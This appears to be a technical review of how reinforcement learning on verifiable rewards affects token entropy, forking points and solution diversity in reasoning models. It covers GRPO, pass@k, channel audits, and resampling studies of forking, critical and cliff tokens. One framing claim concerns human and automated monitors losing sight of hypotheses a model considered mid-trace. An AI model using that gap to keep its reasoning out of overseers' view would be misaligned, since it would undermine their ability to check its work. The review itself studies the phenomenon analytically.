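# High-entropy forking tokens and the loss of hypothesis diversity in reasoning models

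## How a reasoning model chooses its next word, and how diversity is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At most positions one token is almost certain to come next, but at a minority of positions several are plausible. Some researchers think these few uncertain positions determine the important choices, such as which method to try or whether to go back and check. They also worry that the usual way of training such models, which rewards correct final answers, eliminates the alternatives at those positions. A model could then become more accurate while trying fewer methods, and a person reading its output might never learn that it had nearly reached a different conclusion.

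### Probabilities, temperature and entropy

At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these numbers z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Every later prediction depends on the token drawn, so a single draw can in principle change all the text after it.

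T is the temperature, a setting the experimenter chooses. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Temperature changes these probabilities without changing what the model has learned, so two studies can report different amounts of variety for the same model just because they sampled it at different temperatures.

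Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one position:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. When the next token is nearly certain, with one token at probability 0.99 and another at 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. Two equally likely tokens give ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and four give ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats.

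Entropy is a property of a position in the text rather than of a particular word. The word "wait", for example, can be nearly certain in one sentence and unlikely in another. Entropy also does not depend on what the words mean. An even choice between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as an even choice between a plus sign and a minus sign.

### How training changes the probabilities

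Developers train these models in stages, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual order. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of chosen responses to chosen prompts. For reasoning, those responses are worked solutions. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) point out that most problems in such a dataset have only one or a few solutions, so this stage already concentrates probability on a small set of paths.

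Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is usually the last stage of training. The model writes its own answers, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or running code against tests. Mellum2's developers applied RLVR to fine-tuned models because every training prompt allowed an automatic check, which meant they did not need a separate, noisier model to judge answers (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

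Real pipelines depart from this order. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It trained R1 by fine-tuning on a small dataset, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning. A comparison of a model "before and after RLVR" may therefore start from a base model in one study and from a fine-tuned model in another. The second kind of comparison does not measure any narrowing that the fine-tuning caused.

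A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers; DeepSeek-AI used 16, at temperature 1. Each answer earns a reward r, in the simplest case 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO then scores each answer against its own group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct answer scores +0.26 and the wrong one scores −3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and, as *NGRPO* (2025) notes, the group provides no learning signal.

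The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above zero and lowers it for the rest, within limits on how much one step can change it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an answer receives the same score, whether it determined the method or only closed a bracket. Two correct answers in a group also receive the same score whether or not they use the same method, so the formula gives no extra reward for a second way of solving the problem.

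### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then:

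pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.44. It underestimates on average because it treats the k picks as draws with replacement, which can pick the same wrong answer twice. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states the assumptions that the samples are independent draws from the same prompt and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

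A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@100. For example, on a test of ten problems, Model A might solve seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never, while Model B solves the same seven 40% of the time and the other three 3% of the time.

| Samples per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.775 |
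| 100 | 0.700 | 0.986 |

Model A's success rate on a single try is more than twice Model B's. Model B overtakes it at the sixth sample, because small chances accumulate over repeated samples. A 3% chance per sample gives about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 samples. Real models do have such low success rates on some problems. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Even at 0.005, about 39% of runs of 100 samples would include a correct program.

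For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps a large batch of samples but not a single attempt. A study that tests two models at the same temperature may therefore use a poor setting for one of them. Pass@k also counts correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning. Because it requires only one success per problem, it doesn't measure how many different methods a model finds.

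### Four things that researchers call diversity

Two solutions can differ only in wording, notation or the order of lines. A common measure of this variation is the share of distinct word sequences in a batch of answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) scores diversity in wording, arithmetic steps and final answers separately, which is useful because one score can change without the others.

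Difference of method is harder to define. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) counts 7×5−10−1 and 7×5−(10+1) as one solution. For ordinary mathematics, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, say that two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, in how they set the problem up, or in viewpoint (coordinates against classical geometry, for example). Pairs of human annotators agreed on 80% of 80 test cases, so people can apply this definition, but not always consistently. Standard text-distance measures did poorly by comparison. Light rewording was enough to make the measured distance between solutions with the same approach larger than that between solutions with different approaches.

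Lee and colleagues also show that a model's pass@k can rise while the variety of its methods falls. GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1 on olympiad problems from 15.2% to 27.8% and its pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%. On a separate set of problems with several known approaches, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Because the two measurements come from different problems, they do not show both changes happening on the same problem.

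Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, put the distinction between wording and method into an equation. Among correct solutions with valid reasoning, and with each solution assigned to exactly one method:

total entropy = entropy over methods + average entropy within a method

Training that standardises phrasing shrinks only the last term. Yu and colleagues take the exponential of the entropy over methods to get an effective number of methods. This number is 2 if a model splits evenly between two methods, and 1.38 if it uses one 90% of the time and the other 10%.

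When a problem has one right answer, variety in final answers is error, and good training should remove it, but an open question may have several answers worth considering. Agreement on the answer also reveals little about the reasoning behind it. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models' traces across 21 language pairs and found, in every pair, that matching answers could come with different steps or a different order of steps.

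The remaining kind of diversity is among the hypotheses still open midway through a trace. Resampling can reveal these by cutting a trace, say after 200 tokens, and having the model write the rest 100 times. If 60 continuations end in the answer 12 and 40 in the answer 15, two hypotheses are open at that point. By token 400, all 100 continuations might end in 12. Someone who reads only the finished trace sees 12 and may see no sign of 15. A model can also give varied answers across runs while keeping almost no alternatives open within any single trace, if it commits to an answer in its first sentence but to a different one on each run.

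Average token entropy, which developers usually log during training, measures none of these directly. Yu and colleagues point out that it pools successful and failed traces. Suppose correct traces average 0.3 nats and failed ones 0.6. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.45 to 0.36, although neither kind of trace has become more certain. Failed traces did have higher entropy in all 12 of the model endpoints they display, and the gap held at 10 of them in a stricter comparison on shared questions. So part of an "entropy collapse", the rapid fall in average entropy that often accompanies reinforcement learning, may come from having fewer failed traces.

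Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, report cases where token entropy fell while the variety of strategic phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", rose or stayed high. They counted stock phrases of three to five words, so their measure reflects wording as much as method. Even so, these cases are a reason not to treat lower average token entropy as proof that a model has fewer ideas.

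### Three definitions of a fork

Like "diversity", "fork" has more than one definition, and the most common is high entropy. The claim that "forking tokens" drive RLVR comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines these as the top 20% of tokens by entropy, which in its sample meant those above 0.672 nats. A 60/40 probability split between two tokens is enough to reach that.

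Under an older definition, from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), a token is a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. Below, "forking token" has this meaning, and "high-entropy token" refers to tokens that fit the other definition.

Another approach compares the model before and after training. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) ran a base model and its RLVR-trained version over the same text and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position. The differences were very small at most positions, and the team treats the few positions with larger differences as candidates for critical decisions.

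These definitions can select different tokens. If "so", "thus" and "hence" are equally likely at a position, its entropy is 1.10 nats, well into the top fifth, yet all three may lead to the same answer. If the model instead copies a minus sign correctly with probability 0.92 and drops it with probability 0.08, the entropy is only 0.28 nats, but dropping the sign makes the solution wrong. Training might also teach a model to put its final answer in a box, which changes the probabilities sharply at that position without changing the answer.

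Measurements support part of this. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning*, most tokens in strategic phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such phrases, a share kept low by the rarity of strategic phrases. The overlap between high entropy and large training changes seems to depend on the training recipe and the measure used. On mathematical text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed its log-probability. The Qwen Pilot Team found that one recipe changed mostly uncertain positions, while a less constrained one also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. These results can both be true, since a rank correlation over all tokens can be high simply because most confident positions barely change. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought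 Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a trace. Neither measuring entropy nor comparing models before and after training tests how replacing a token affects what follows.

### The claims to test

The worry about lost hypotheses joins four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A few tokens decide the outcome of a trace. Testing this means replacing tokens and watching the answer, since entropy alone cannot settle it.
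2. Training on correct answers suppresses the alternatives at those tokens, beyond merely removing mistakes.
3. Answers become more alike as a result, in method or in conclusion and not just in wording.
4. People and automated monitors who oversee the model lose sight of alternatives that were still live while it was writing.

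## Measurements of uncertainty in reasoning traces

If a few tokens decide the outcome of a trace, the model should have little choice at most of the others. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. They sampled its answers to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, at temperature 1 and recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of these positions. If the model is choosing between only two tokens, that means the likelier one has a probability of at least about 99.9%. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats.

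The second figure follows from defining a high-entropy token as one in the top 20%. The finding is that the distribution is very uneven, with practically no choice of token at half the positions.

The entropy at which the top 20% begins can also differ considerably between models. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, report that the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged only 0.09 nats per token when writing solutions to grade-school word problems, so its most uncertain fifth of positions can average at most about 0.45 nats. Most of that model's "high-entropy tokens" might not qualify as such in Qwen3-8B.

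### Which words the model is unsure about

To see what kinds of words the model writes at high-entropy and low-entropy positions, Wang and colleagues took every token that appeared more than 100 times and averaged the entropy over the positions where the model wrote it. They then listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest.

Many of the tokens with the highest average entropy were connectives. Some mark a contrast or a change of direction ("wait", "however", "unless"), while others continue an argument ("thus", "also") or give a reason ("since", "because"). Words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", also had high averages. The tokens with the lowest averages were often word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Most tokens in between served both to connect parts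 of the reasoning and to complete a word or expression, to some degree.

This is roughly what one would expect from grammar alone, since a new sentence can start in many ways but only one ending fits after the first half of a long word. A model writing a recipe would presumably show a similar pattern. The lists alone therefore don't establish that high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues took them as a sign of this, and supported the interpretation with a test that changed the temperature at those positions.

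The lists also rank words by their average entropy, so they don't show what share of uncertain positions connectives occupy. "Unless" can have a high average and still be rare. Papamichalis and Ruane measured this share on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In the fifth of positions where the model was most uncertain, only about a third of the tokens it wrote were connectives or formatting (32% on grade-school problems and 33% on harder competition problems). This is hard to reconcile with the common summary that high-entropy tokens are mostly words like "wait" and "thus".

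### Uncertain tokens and planning tokens

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning*, by a different team, looked for planning directly. The researchers extracted every phrase of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions and used a language model to group phrases with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the largest share of solutions, reasoning that a phrase like "let's try a different approach" recurs across many problems, while a line of algebra is specific to one. They labeled every token in a kept phrase as planning and every other token as execution.

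Most planning tokens had high entropy, which here means the top 30% of positions, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens did any planning.

The low figure is compatible with a real link between uncertainty and planning, but it rules out using entropy alone to find planning. Suppose 30% of the tokens in a trace have high entropy, and planning tokens make up 2% of the trace. If 60% of the planning tokens have high entropy, they account for 1.2 of every 30 high-entropy tokens, or 4%, which is twice their share of the whole trace. Even if all of them had high entropy, they would account for less than 7%.

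The definition of planning also misses some planning steps, because it relies on a list of stock phrases that the team describe as precise rather than exhaustive. In one of their example traces, the model decides to set k = b + c. A list of stock phrases could include "maybe I can" but not the choice of b + c, which may matter more to the solution than any phrase around it. Conversely, the definition counts the last word of "let's try a different approach" as planning, although that word is close to forced once the model has written the rest. The team suggest that many of the remaining high-entropy tokens are variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the line of reasoning unchanged. This is plausible, but they did not test it by replacing any of those tokens.

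### Entropy as an upper limit

There is an exact relation between how uncertain a token is and how much it can reveal about the outcome. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, derive it for RLVR, building on earlier work in reinforcement learning. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(token; reward | text so far) = H(token | text so far) − H(token | reward, text so far)

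The first term on the right is the token entropy. The second is the uncertainty about the token that remains once we know whether the trace succeeded. The second term can't be negative, so a token's information about the outcome can't exceed its entropy.

The information a token carries about the result can be far below the token's entropy. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus", and the choice doesn't affect the result. Knowing the result doesn't help predict the word, so the entropy is 0.693 nats with or without that knowledge, and the information is zero. In the earlier example, the model drops a minus sign with probability 0.08. Suppose that a correct copy always leads to a right answer and a dropped sign never does. The result then reveals the token, so the entropy given the result is zero, and the information equals the token's full entropy of 0.28 nats, which is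 more than the "so" or "thus" choice provides despite its higher entropy.

He and colleagues therefore treat a token's entropy as an upper limit on its credit for the result, not as an estimate of that credit. A pass-or-fail outcome has an entropy of at most 0.693 nats, and no token can carry more information about the outcome than that. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 nats is just below this maximum, so among tokens above the threshold, higher entropy hardly raises the limit on credit.

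The ceiling means that each near-certain token carries little information on average, but such tokens may still matter together. If a trace had 5,000 near-certain positions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip that ruins the answer, 39% of such traces would fail. Yet each position would have an entropy of only about 0.001 nats, well inside the bottom half of Wang and colleagues' distribution. The example overstates the failure rate because real models can notice and repair some slips, but it is still a reason to doubt that failures must start at the uncertain positions.

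He and colleagues also compared the entropy of tokens in correct and failed answers that a model wrote during training. They classed a token as high-entropy if its entropy was above the average for its group of answers, and about 25% of tokens met this threshold. The entropy distributions for correct and failed answers were nearly identical among low-entropy tokens, but failed answers consistently had greater density in the high-entropy tail.

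A link between entropy and failure does not show that the model went wrong at those uncertain tokens. Difficult problems could produce both more uncertainty and more failures, although Yu and colleagues' comparison on shared questions makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. An early mistake could also cause the later uncertainty, since it may leave the model with inconsistent equations. He and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. Entropy depends only on the text before a token, so it is the same whichever token the model then draws. The link therefore describes the situation the model was in and cannot measure the effect of the choice it made there.

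### Splitting entropy into three choices

Papamichalis and Ruane's "channel audit" separates the kinds of uncertainty a model has at a given position, which token entropy adds together. For example, when a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", it could have gone straight to the content without a connective, used a different connective, or written 7 instead of 12.

The first step is to choose a list of tokens that organise the text, called scaffold tokens. The standard list has 71 connectives and similar words ("wait", "so", "but", "maybe", "check"), along with punctuation, spacing and formatting markers. It excludes mathematical operators because an operator in a solution is part of the calculation. Everything not on the list counts as content.

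The second step is to add up the probabilities of all the listed tokens at a position. The total, s, is the chance that the next token is scaffold. The third is to rescale the probabilities inside each group so that they sum to one, and compute an entropy for each: H_S for the choice among scaffold tokens and H_C for the choice among content tokens. Then:

H = H_b(s) + s × H_S + (1 − s) × H_C

H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the entropy of the binary choice between scaffold and content. The formula is a textbook identity that holds exactly for any list, so the only judgement is what to put on the list.

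Papamichalis and Ruane constructed two positions to show how choosing by total entropy can lead to the wrong one. The first is at a boundary between two thoughts, and the second is in the middle of a calculation. All values are in nats.

| | Boundary between thoughts | Middle of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or content? H_b(s) | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold token? s × H_S | 0.805 | 0.033 |
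| Which content? (1 − s) × H_C | 0.042 | 1.316 |
| Total entropy H | 1.540 | 1.447 |
| Content entropy H_C | 0.083 | 1.343 |

At the boundary, the model has an even chance of writing a connective, and the choice of connective is about as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words. But there is little uncertainty about the content, whose entropy is equivalent to one token having a probability of about 98%. In the middle of the calculation, the model will almost certainly write content, and the choice is almost as uncertain as one among four equally likely tokens. Ranking the two positions by total entropy would put the boundary first, even though content entropy is 16 times as high in the middle of the calculation.

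The two rankings disagree less often in real models. In solutions generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, total entropy and content entropy ranked about 15% of randomly chosen pairs of positions in opposite order. Still, when Papamichalis and Ruane ranked positions by content entropy instead of total entropy, more than 40% of the top-20% set was replaced.

They call a position scaffold-driven when the first two terms of the formula together exceed the third. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are older and not trained for reasoning, 0 to 3% of the top-20% set was scaffold-driven. The share was 19 to 24% in general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and 26 to 41% in models trained on mathematics or distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

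Training for reasoning appears to move models' uncertainty into connectives, but much of the difference depends on who wrote the text they process. In their main comparison, Papamichalis and Ruane ran every model over the same reference solutions, which none of the models had written. The share of uncertainty at connectives was 21% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 41% in the distilled reasoning model. When the models wrote their own solutions to grade-school problems, the difference between ordinary and reasoning models nearly disappeared, with shares of 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 33% for its instruction-tuned version and 35% for the distilled model.

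The shares also depend on which words are listed as scaffold. Adding 81 function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, raised the scaffold-driven share in one Pythia model from 0.4% to 28.9% and cut content's share of the distilled model's entropy from 62% to 31%. "Content" in the standard audit therefore includes a lot of ordinary grammar, so the 59 to 74% of high-entropy positions that are not scaffold-driven can't all be assumed to be choices about mathematics. The audit covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

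### Do connectives steer the reasoning?

Setting connectives aside may exclude the words that change the direction of the reasoning. A model may go back and check its work after writing "wait" but carry on after writing "so". Papamichalis and Ruane acknowledge this possibility and give a minimal example. A model first writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always writes a after "Wait" and b after "So". Content entropy is zero at both steps because the connective fully determines the content. But the answer is equally likely to be a or b, and all of that randomness comes from the choice of connective.

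In one experiment, researchers substituted different connectives at the same point in the distilled model's reasoning traces and compared the first content tokens that followed. The mutual information between the connective and the first content token was 0.81 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.85.

An effect of 0.81 nats is large, since fully determining an even choice between two tokens would take only 0.693 nats. It shows that connectives are not interchangeable and that content entropy alone can miss a fork. However, the effect is measured at the first content token, which is a long way from the final answer. The standard list also counts articles and pronouns as content, so some of the 0.81 nats could reflect grammar, since "because" and "however" tend to precede different kinds of words. Papamichalis and Ruane state that the figure proves that connectives influence later content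 but does not measure how much of the variety in answers connectives account for.

They also tested whether token scores show which parts of a solution matter. They kept half the tokens in each of the distilled model's solutions to grade-school problems and asked the model to answer from what was left. It was right 75.5% of the time with the full text, 38.7% with randomly chosen tokens, and 19.9% with the tokens of highest total entropy. Ranking tokens by content entropy instead gave 52.2%.

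Most of that improvement came from copying, because solutions often state the answer in words before the end. After Papamichalis and Ruane deleted those statements and the final sentence, a closely related content score gave 12.0%, compared with 12.4% for random tokens and 40.5% for a random unbroken block of text. This result counts against entropy as a general measure of importance. It is weaker evidence about forks, because a word such as "wait" could redirect a solution when the model writes it but be useless later as an isolated fragment.

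### Two positions with the same entropy

Suppose a model's next word is either "wait" or "so", each with probability one half, and 60% of its continuations end in the right answer. In one case, each word leads to the right answer 60% of the time. In another, "wait" leads to it 90% of the time and "so" 30%. The next-token entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, and each term of the channel audit is also the same in both. But the choice of word carries about 0.2 nats of information about the outcome in the second case and none in the first.

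To tell the two versions apart, researchers have to insert each word at this point and resample the rest of the trace many times. Logging more traces would not normally help. Two long traces almost never share their first few hundred tokens exactly, so an ordinary log contains only one continuation from this point.

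## Experiments that rewrite a trace from a chosen point

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues ran this kind of test at every position of an answer, using a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, called the base path, and the researchers record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. At each position they take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten. For each one, they keep the base path up to that point, add the token, and have the model write the rest 30 times.
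3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. They calculate the share of each final answer, first for each token and then for the position as a whole, giving more weight to likelier tokens and continuations.

Suppose a model is working out who the British head of state is and has just written "The current year is". It writes "2021" next with probability 0.7 and "2024" with probability 0.3. If 90% of continuations from "2021" end in Queen Elizabeth and none from "2024" do, then 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all continuations from this position end in that answer. Once the model writes "2021", the share rises to 90%. A fork therefore appears as a jump in the answer shares from one position to the next.

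Shares based on 30 continuations are noisy, so the researchers used a statistical test to look for jumps. They measured how far the shares at each position had moved from those at the start and fitted straight-line segments to the resulting curve. They counted an answer as having a change point if at least one break in the curve was more than nine times as probable as none (a Bayes factor above 9), which corresponds to a probability above 90%.

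One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and asks for an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to position 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. The base path continued with "Mia" at that position, and from then on almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19, 1967. When the researchers put "Robin" there instead, the final answers were completely different. This sensitivity isn't visible in the finished text. When asked for its answer at the end of the base path, the model gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%, although Robin Tunney was its most common answer over 300 attempts from the beginning.

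Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious importance. In a word problem about energy use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". (The right answer was 21.)

### How often forks appeared

The researchers tested about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The table's last column gives their estimate of the chance that a model writes the whole answer without sampling a token that greatly changes the outcome. With two possible answers, a great change is one at least as large as a shift from 50/50 to about 92/8.

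| Task | Answers with a change point | Chance of avoiding a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze (stories with two possible endings) | 7% | 27% |

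The samples are small, so AQuA's 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 48%. The test also produced many false positives on answers whose shares hardly changed, and the researchers tuned it by hand to reduce these errors.

A change point can also occur without a choice between lines of reasoning. In many LastLetter answers, the shares stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final answer and then collapsed, as they must once any uncertain answer is written.

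The two columns can disagree, as they do for CoinFlip, where no answer had a change point but the chance of avoiding a large shift was only 20%. This can happen because a token that has a 5% probability and reverses the answer hardly moves the overall curve, but the risk accumulates over a long text. With thirty such positions, the chance of avoiding every such token would be 21%. Across all the questions, the correlation between the two measures was about zero.

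All these results are for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which predates reasoning models. The researchers prompted it to think step by step on most tasks. The results show that a single token can change an answer, but the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Smoother curves with more samples

If an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations typically misses by about 9 percentage points, so a curve of such estimates looks jagged even if no token affects the answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each likely token, and with 1,000 on two questions. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a small version of MMLU. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, at every sentence, generating 1.77 billion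 tokens in total. An autonomous AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

With more samples, the curves became smooth except for sharp changes at a few forking points. The paper concludes that the noise is "largely an artifact of sampling". Pure sampling noise should shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes were −0.49 on the two questions with 1,000 samples and −0.48 for each model on the full set.

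The newer data support the claim that the token the model actually writes usually makes little difference to the odds of each answer. They do not establish that most token choices lead to the same result, and a smooth curve can hide rare alternatives that lead elsewhere, as in CoinFlip. The 2024 paper says in its discussion that many paths "end in similar places", but neither it nor *Forking Fast* gives a percentage.

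The paper measures a jump by the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. It analyzed jumps above 15% in 35 questions and jumps above 20% in 21, which suggests that large jumps occur in a minority of answers. These jumps also span few tokens. Near forks, resampling every 16 tokens instead of every 4 effectively missed the fork and more than doubled the error. The continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, so long traces could behave differently.

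### Tokens that ruin a solution

On problems with a known answer, researchers can track a simpler number, the chance that a continuation ends in the right answer. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured this chance for 200 wrong solutions by the base model Llama-3-8B, sampling 64 continuations from every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 continuations succeeded and fewer than 5% succeeded from any later point. They found one in 199 of the 200 solutions. This count is not very informative by itself, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer must lose its last chance of success somewhere.

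The replacement test is more informative. In one word problem, replacing the critical token "owed" with "paid" made a correct solution much more likely. When the researchers banned the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which identifies critical tokens by a different method, reports that replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens did.

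Forcing a replacement for the critical token doesn't show how likely the model was to avoid the mistake by itself. If the model chose the critical token 95% of the time and succeeded 30% of the time after choosing another token, those other tokens would add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall chance of success.

Few of these tokens look like turning points in an argument. Numbers and operators made up 45 of the 100 critical tokens in grade-school problems and 56 of the 100 in harder ones. Function words, which include conjunctions, made up 18 and 23 respectively. The critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked in 65% of the grade-school solutions and 87% of the harder ones. In the harder problems, it came before the marked error more often than after it.

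Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the token at which the chance of success falls sharply, even if it does not reach zero. They also used 64 continuations per token. A cliff token is one where the estimated success rate drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error:

drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the drop

In practice, the drop has to exceed 18 to 24 points, depending on the starting level. From 50%, for example, a fall to 25% qualifies but a fall to 30% does not. In one trace, the model was factorising 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Most continuations from that point failed.

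They examined 1,610 traces from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters and found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of them. To check that these tokens mattered, they generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. Of the 358 traces with cliffs, 116 still reached the right answer. On one competition problem, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one cliff and from 44% to 16% at another, then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

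### Can a near-certain token be a cliff?

Cliff tokens tended to have higher entropy than other tokens. But in the Qwen3 models, which the researchers ran with the longer "thinking" mode off, most cliff tokens were the model's top choice. "Near-certain" in the table means entropy below 0.056 nats, so the top choice had a probability above 99%.

| Model | Cliff tokens that were the top choice | Cliff tokens at near-certain positions | All tokens at near-certain positions |
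|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 48% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 44% | 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72% | 30% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 22% | 67% |

Ko and colleagues treat the near-certain cases as a distinct type of failure, in which the model walks into a mistake with confidence. A model can certainly do that, but the mistake cannot then appear as a sudden fall in its chance of success. The chance before a token already takes into account how likely the model is to write it. If the model writes a token with probability π, then:

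drop = (1 − π) × (average success after the other tokens − success after this token)

The second factor is at most 1, so a token with 99% probability can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point. A cliff requires a drop of at least 18 points, so the cliffs at near-certain tokens must come mostly from sampling error or from some artefact of restarting the text at that point.

Sampling error could plausibly produce that many. If the true success rate stays at 50%, chance alone creates an apparent cliff about once every 300 tokens, and traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The new continuations also suggest sampling error. In Qwen3-8B's failed traces, restarting from before the first cliff raised the success rate by only 11 to 15 points on average, less than the minimum drop that counts as a cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 27 and 37 points.

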